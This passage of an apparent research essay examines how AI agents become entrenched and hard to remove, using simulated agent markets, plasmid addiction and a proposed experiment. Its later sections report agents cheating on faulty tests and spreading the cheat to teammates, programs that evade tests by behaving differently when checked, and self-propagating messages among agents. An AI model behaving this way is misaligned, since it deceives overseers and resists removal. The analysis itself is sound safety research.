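Poor agents are the most informative. An organization that removes the worst systems will drop poor agents at the same rate whether or not they are entangled, while one that removes the systems that are easiest to remove will drop many more of the portable ones. Good agents are less informative because few organizations want to drop them.

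Staff tend to rate a familiar agent highly, so a researcher who relied on their ratings would mistake some of the effect of entanglement for quality. It would be better to give each agent the same past claims and have the answers graded by people who don't know which agent produced them. Every agent in the test should also have the same feeds and records. Otherwise the entangled agent would score well because of its connections, which a rival could also have if someone paid to build them.

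Agents collect connections as they age, so an agent that the company drops in its third month never has the chance to collect many. The surviving agents will therefore be heavily connected, even if their connections did nothing to protect them. To avoid this bias, a researcher would record each agent's quality and connections at the same age, before the company decides whether to keep it, and then follow all of the agents, including those the company later drops.

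If the true yearly removal rates were 40 percent for poor portable agents and 15 percent for poor entangled ones, the study would need about 50 of each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. For good agents, with rates of 10 and 5 percent, it would need more than 400 of each. A company with twenty agents can't do this alone, but a large vendor or an industry group could. Swanson and Dans had 758 systems, enough for the comparison among poor agents if at least 50 were of each kind, but they studied how long managers expected to keep systems, not which ones the managers later removed.

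A change that makes a system easier or harder to remove without affecting its quality would be even more informative. Suppose a vendor sells two similar agents and releases a tool that exports all of one agent's records and connections in a standard format. If customers then drop that agent more often, but drop the other at the same rate as before, the difficulty of removal had been keeping the first one in use.

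Forced removals, such as the Pentagon's, can't show whether organizations remove the worst system or the easiest one, because the order applied to Claude however good or entangled it was in each office. They do show how well people estimate the difficulty of removal, which matters because managers act on the difficulty they expect. Pentagon users expected the change to take 18 months, and it took seven. The users may have exaggerated because they wanted to keep Claude, and work also goes faster under an urgent order than on an ordinary budget. But if managers commonly overestimate by this much, many of the systems that organizations keep as too hard to remove would be fairly easy to replace.

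## Experiments on traits that spread without intent

In records from real organizations, the effects of a system's quality, the difficulty of removing it and managers' habits are hard to separate. In a simulated population of agents, researchers can choose which agents to remove and what their replacements copy, then observe which traits spread.

### A simulated market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* reports an experiment of this kind from October 2026. Each run had 20 AI agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, every agent had to multiply the same two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

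Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but every token the agent wrote cost one unit. The program removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt with some variation.

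The researchers never told the agents what the market paid for or that they could go bankrupt. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and got no feedback, so none of them could plan to survive. The model that rewrote the prompts was not given the payment rule either.

The researchers ran each version ten times. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the market where mistakes cost money, and the average answer grew from 312 to 443 tokens. In the market where tokens cost money, the average answer shrank from 309 to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. By the end, prompts in the first market told agents to work step by step and check their calculations. Prompts in the second included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

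The payment rules put strong selection pressure on the first agents. An agent in the first market had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even, and at 37 percent accuracy it lost an average of 215 units a round. In the second market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round. An agent that wrote 160 tokens also lost money, but it lasted until its 17th round. Agents in that market could therefore become more common just by going bankrupt more slowly than the others.

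### Change without selection

A third version had no money. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. This turnover was at least as high as in the two markets, which lost an average of 0.7 and 2.0 agents a round.

Accuracy in this neutral version still rose from 38 to 67 percent. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but the model may tend to add instructions that encourage it to work for longer when it rewrites prompts. If so, rewriting alone could explain about half of the 57-point gain in the market that fined mistakes. Selection explains at least some of the rest, since that market ended with significantly higher accuracy than the neutral version. In the market that charged for tokens, selection would have had to overcome the same tendency.

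Each prompt descended from one of a run's 20 original prompts, so the researchers could trace the lineages. After 25 rounds, an average of 5.1 of the 20 lineages survived in runs that charged for mistakes, 1.3 in runs that charged for tokens, and 6.7 in neutral runs. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all the remaining agents' prompts descended from a single original, which never happened in the neutral runs.

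Chance alone eliminated two-thirds of the founders. It also left the largest lineage in the neutral version with 32 percent of the agents on average, compared with 5 percent under an even split among the founders. So an insurer that finds a third of its agents descend from one setup can't conclude that the setup had any advantage.

### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, though no one set out to lower it, because the model usually has to write out its working to get such sums right. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was almost as high in the neutral version (0.78), so the link came from the model, not the market. Biologists call such traits correlated. Because they share a cause, selection on one also changes the other.

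Agents could become harder to remove in the same way if the connections that make them useful also make removal harder. Suppose an insurer ranks its agents by usefulness alone and copies the top half. If usefulness follows a bell curve, the chosen agents are on average 0.8 standard deviations more useful than the whole group. If the correlation between usefulness and number of connections is 0.5, they are also 0.4 standard deviations above average in connections. With a group average of ten connections and a standard deviation of four, the chosen agents average 11.6. Their copies will also tend to collect more connections if they inherit whatever led the chosen agents to collect theirs.

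Hendrycks's argument depends on organizations hesitating to remove entangled systems, but here the insurer would end up with more connections even if it could remove any agent for free. A study that found rising removal costs would need to distinguish between these two mechanisms.

No one has measured how strongly the usefulness of office agents is linked to how hard they are to remove, and good design might weaken the link. The agents in the simulated market had only a tool for submitting answers. With a calculator, they could probably have been accurate while writing very little, and charging for tokens would have done less damage. Standard formats and documented interfaces could similarly make useful claims agents easier to remove, because departments would get what they need without depending on one agent's peculiarities.

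### What the market leaves out

None of the agents in the market were hard to remove, because the program deleted bankrupt agents instantly and nothing else in the simulation relied on their work. The researchers also fixed the rules of replacement, including how many survivors could serve as parents. The experiment shows that selection under such rules can change a population of prompts within 25 rounds, but it doesn't show that organizations follow similar rules.

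The researchers used one model and one kind of problem, and they adjusted the number of agents, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction after a pilot. A customer who checked the answers would also stop paying for 10 percent accuracy. The researchers reply that in some kinds of work no one can check the results, or no one does.

In a different simulation, users made the copying decision. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each ran an AI assistant. Each user chose one of three models and told the assistant to serve either the group or the user. Each then compared earnings with a randomly chosen user, and was more likely to copy that user's choices the more that user had earned.

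In one of the games, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pool, which the game doubles and divides equally. If everyone contributes, everyone gets two units, and if no one does, everyone gets one. A player who stops contributing keeps their unit, but their share of the pool shrinks by half a unit in a group of four and by only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64. In the larger groups, selfish assistants took over and total earnings fell, although each user had only copied someone who was doing better. The users knew which model and instruction they were copying but not the strategy the assistant would follow. Similarly, the insurer's travel team copied the entangled agent's setup without a list of the custom requests behind it.

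In the market, an agent's removal depended on its actual results. When removal depends on a separate test, selection can favor whatever gets past the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an early case in which the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from getting faster. He tested each new variant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while and then rose again. The surviving programs copied themselves slowly, or not at all, under the test conditions and quickly everywhere else, though none had any notion of being tested. Ofria fixed this by tracking speeds in the normal environment and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors there.

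### Plasmids that harm the cells that lose them

Biologists have measured how hard-to-remove genetic elements spread among bacteria. A plasmid is a small piece of DNA that a bacterium carries apart from its chromosome. When the cell divides, each daughter cell usually gets at least one copy, but occasionally one gets none. About 35 percent of plasmids carry a pair of genes that make this loss dangerous to the daughter cell, according to Sünderhauf, Ringger and colleagues (2026), in *CRISPR-Cas is beneficial in plasmid competition, but limited by competitor toxin–antitoxin activity*.

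Some plasmids carry a pair of genes, one for a toxin and one for an antitoxin that breaks down sooner. A cell with the plasmid makes both and stays healthy. In a daughter cell without the plasmid, the antitoxin runs out first, and the toxin takes effect. Biologists call this plasmid addiction. Gerdes, Rasmussen and Molin (1986), in *Unique type of plasmid maintenance function*, reported that one such pair kills cells that have lost the plasmid, and concluded that it keeps the plasmid in the population. *Post-segregational Killing and Phage Inhibition Are Not Mediated by Cell Death* argues that there was little evidence of cell death at natural levels of the toxin. A cell that merely stops growing also leaves no descendants, so the effect on competition is much the same.

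Genes that kill daughter cells lacking a plasmid do not necessarily help the plasmid last. As *A mathematician's guide to plasmids* points out, killing such a cell does not produce another cell that carries the plasmid.

In 2000, Tim Cooper and Jack Heinemann tested the idea by putting a plasmid with the two genes in competition with an otherwise identical plasmid without them. *The coevolution of toxin and antitoxin genes* (Rankin, Turner and colleagues, including Heinemann, 2012) summarizes the result. The plasmid with the genes lost when the two plasmids were in separate lines of cells and could not move between them, but it eliminated its rival when they shared cells. Competing plasmids tend to separate as cells divide, and the toxin harmed the daughter cells that kept only the rival. The advantage therefore came from competition with other plasmids, which *Within host competition selects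 for plasmid encoded toxin–antitoxin systems* (Cooper, Paixao and Heinemann, 2010) studied further.

Rankin and colleagues also worked out when an addictive plasmid can spread among ordinary ones:

a × r × s > c

Here a is the rate at which cells multiply, s is the chance that a division leaves a daughter cell without the plasmid, and c is the burden on the cell of carrying the two genes. The factor r describes which cells benefit when a cell dies. It is 1 if another cell with the same plasmid always takes the dead cell's place, and 0 if the replacement comes at random from the whole population.

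In the example, cells multiply at a rate of 1 per hour, s is 0.0003 and c is 0.0001, so the addictive plasmid spreads only if r is more than one-third. It takes over where bacteria hardly mix and r is 0.75, but dies out where they mix well and r is 0.1. When two competing plasmids share a cell, s can approach 0.5, and r only has to exceed 0.0002. So the same two genes can be a burden or a decisive advantage, depending on whether the cell also contains a competing plasmid.

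The insurer's entangled agent is in a similar position. Its removal cost gives it no advantage over an agent at another company, and may put the insurer at a disadvantage. The cost matters when the same office uses both the entangled agent and a portable one, and the finance director has to drop one of them. Companies that run several systems are easier to persuade to adopt a new one, but they also face this choice more often.

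More recent experiments show limits to the advantage. Effe, Santer and colleagues (2025), in *The combination of active partitioning and toxin-antitoxin systems is most advantageous*, put variants of a plasmid together in the same cells. The basic version disappeared from 7 to 8 percent of cells each time the researchers moved the culture to fresh medium. Adding the toxin genes let it outcompete the basic version, but not a version that cells seldom lost in the first place, which usually did slightly better. If this carries over to offices, being hard to remove will mostly protect systems that organizations would otherwise drop.

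Attempts at removal can also backfire. Some plasmids carry CRISPR-Cas, a mechanism that cuts up the DNA of rival plasmids. Sünderhauf and colleagues introduced one into cells that already contained an addictive plasmid. When they neutralized the toxin, the CRISPR-Cas plasmid benefited from cutting up its rival. When the toxin was active, cutting up the rival harmed the cell, and the CRISPR-Cas plasmid did worse. If the CRISPR-Cas plasmid was in the cell first, it outcompeted the addictive one whether or not the toxin was active. Among 463 natural plasmids that such mechanisms target, only 11 percent carried toxin genes, fewer than chance would predict. This suggests that the targeting of addictive plasmids tends not to last.

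Hosts can also adapt. A bacterium with its own copy of the antitoxin gene can lose the plasmid without harm. In the model by Rankin and colleagues, such bacteria can spread once addictive plasmids are common. The toxin genes are then only a burden, so plasmids without them return, and the cycle can start again. A tool that exports an agent's records and connections would similarly remove the advantage of being entangled. If companies later stopped paying for the tool because they no longer needed it, the advantage could return.

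Plasmid addiction differs from the AI case in two ways. A bacterium can't foresee what losing its plasmid will do, whereas the finance director knows about the $300,000 cost and keeps the agent to avoid it. The plasmid carries its toxin genes into every new host, so each copy is hard to remove from the start, whereas an entangled agent leaves most of its connections behind when it is copied to another office. Plasmid addiction is therefore good evidence that difficulty of removal can spread when copies inherit it in full, and weaker evidence for systems that have to become entangled again in each office.

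### Parts that become indispensable without improving anything

Dependence can also grow without selection favoring it. The biologist Arlin Stoltzfus explained how in 1999 and named the process constructive neutral evolution. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a clock whose central gear drives the hands. Someone adds another gear with its own source of power, and nothing changes. When the central gear later loses its power, the extra gear drives it and the clock keeps running. The clock is no more accurate, but removing the extra gear would now stop it.

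*The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit, 2025) describes the same steps in a cell. Protein B happens to stick to protein A, which doesn't benefit the cell. Then a mutation deforms A. Normally selection would eliminate the mutation, but B holds A in its working shape, so the mutation does no harm and can spread by chance. From then on, the cell needs B to stay attached. Only a reversal of that particular mutation would let A work without B again, while many other mutations could make the cell depend on B even more, so the process is more likely to repeat than to reverse.

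The parasite *Trypanosoma brucei* shows how far such a process might go. It uses more than 1,000 guide molecules and 70 proteins to correct its genetic messages at over 3,000 points. These corrections only restore what its ancestors' genes encoded directly. Some biologists dispute this kind of explanation, though Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit cite a recent laboratory demonstration of the process.

*On causal roles and selected effects* applies the idea to toxins and antitoxins. Suppose an organism has a gene that happens to counteract a toxin before the toxin exists. Once the toxin appears, deleting the gene harms the organism, even though selection may never have favored the gene for protecting against the toxin.

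The insurer could become dependent on the claims agent in the same way. Suppose the agent notes whether each form has a signature, although a clerk already checks. When the clerk retires, the manager leaves the post empty because no unsigned claims are getting through. Claims are checked no better than before, but if the insurer now removes the agent, unsigned claims will get through. The agent became harder to remove even though it did not beat a rival and no one kept it for its signature check.

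Restoring a manual check means hiring and training someone, whereas letting one lapse takes no effort. Suppose the agent duplicates ten manual checks, and each year 20 percent of the remaining checks lapse while staff restore 2 percent of the lapsed ones. After five years, the insurer will depend on the agent for six or seven of the ten.

This could happen at a company with a single AI agent that no one ever reviews, so growing dependence alone is not evidence of deployment-time selection. But selection can preserve dependence it did not create. Once the clerk has gone, the company is less likely to drop the agent in a budget review, just as selection in the cell eliminates any mutation that detaches protein B. Hard-to-remove agents can therefore arise in the worked model without an accommodating template or a vendor who wants to trap customers.

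### Behavior that passes between running agents

An agent can also pick up a habit from another agent that is still running. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The agents' instructions were not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to report a task they could not complete. Vaid ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, whose underlying models stayed fixed.

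Seven percent of agents broke the rule when working alone. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer judged the work, it rejected almost every cheat, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheat. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 percent in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. No one dropped or copied agents according to whether they cheated, so the rise came from changes in the agents rather than from selection, and it belongs to the transmission term of the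 Price equation.

The effect had limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also faded when a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. After the handover, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

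*Mind Viruses* (2026) combines direct transmission with selection. The researchers wrote messages that included a request to pass them on, then sent them along chains of AI agents in which only the messages that got through continued. The messages changed slightly as they spread. After 20 steps, some surviving variants spread better than others, which suggests that selection can make messages better at spreading even when all the agents stay in place.

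None of these experiments measured how hard the agents were to remove. But if office agents can see one another's work, an agent told to follow a strict template might start producing custom layouts after seeing others do so. Removing the entangled agent would not then undo the habit.

### An experiment with removal costs

A direct test would need agents of equal quality, removal costs that someone has to pay, and a comparison group without selection. The design below borrows the structure of the simulated market. Each run simulates an insurer with 20 agents. Ten start from the strict template and ten from the accommodating template, which takes custom requests. All the agents pass their claims to the same fixed program, so they make identical decisions.

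In every round, simulated departments request information and write software that uses what they get. Both kinds of agent supply the same facts, but software written for a custom layout works with only one agent. The experimenters should measure the removal cost rather than assign it. When an agent leaves, a coding system has to make the departments' software work with the replacement, and the price of that work is the removal cost.

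After each round, six agents leave. New agents copy the template of a randomly chosen survivor, but not its connections. The versions of the experiment differ in who chooses the six and who pays for the rebuilding.

| Version | Who chooses the agents to drop | Who pays for rebuilding | Likely cause if accommodating agents gain share only from this version on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No one; the program picks at random | The experimenters | A flaw in the setup, or habits passing between agents |
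| Free removal | A manager | The experimenters | Managers prefer these agents for other reasons |
| Costly removal | A manager with a fixed budget | The manager's budget | Difficulty of removal |

The experimenters could then repeat the costly version, drawing replacements from a supply that is always half one template and half the other. Any remaining advantage for accommodating agents would come from persistence, and comparing the two results would show how much copying adds.

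The experiment should mainly measure the share of agents with each template. The average difficulty of removing an agent would be misleading, since it could rise even in the neutral version as surviving agents collected connections. If managers dropped agents at the rates in the worked model, and 30 percent of the accommodating agents that were still easy to remove became entangled between reviews, the accommodating share in a very large company would rise from 50 to about 84 percent over ten reviews. With only 20 agents, chance alone would typically move the share by almost 30 points in either direction. Ten runs per version, as in the simulated market, would probably be too few, and about twenty would be a better start.

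The managers should be people, because a language model may be less reluctant than a person to spend a budget on rebuilding. Three versions with twenty runs each would need 60 managers if each handled one company. The managers should not know that there are two templates. Half of them could see the true cost of each removal, while the others had to estimate it. If only the managers who estimated costs kept too many accommodating agents, the cause would be overestimates like the one at the Pentagon.

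The agents should not know about the reviews or see one another's work, though later versions could relax each condition. Telling the agents about the reviews would show whether any of them act to stay in use, as Mallen's influence-seekers would. Giving them a shared record would show whether the habit of accepting custom requests spreads without copying. The experimenters should also record removal costs during normal work, because a separate test could favor agents that behave differently when tested.

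If the budget covers all the rebuilding a manager could want, costly removal becomes free, and if it covers none, the manager can drop only agents without connections. Running the experiment at several budgets would show how much an insurer has to set aside for removals before accommodating agents stop gaining share.
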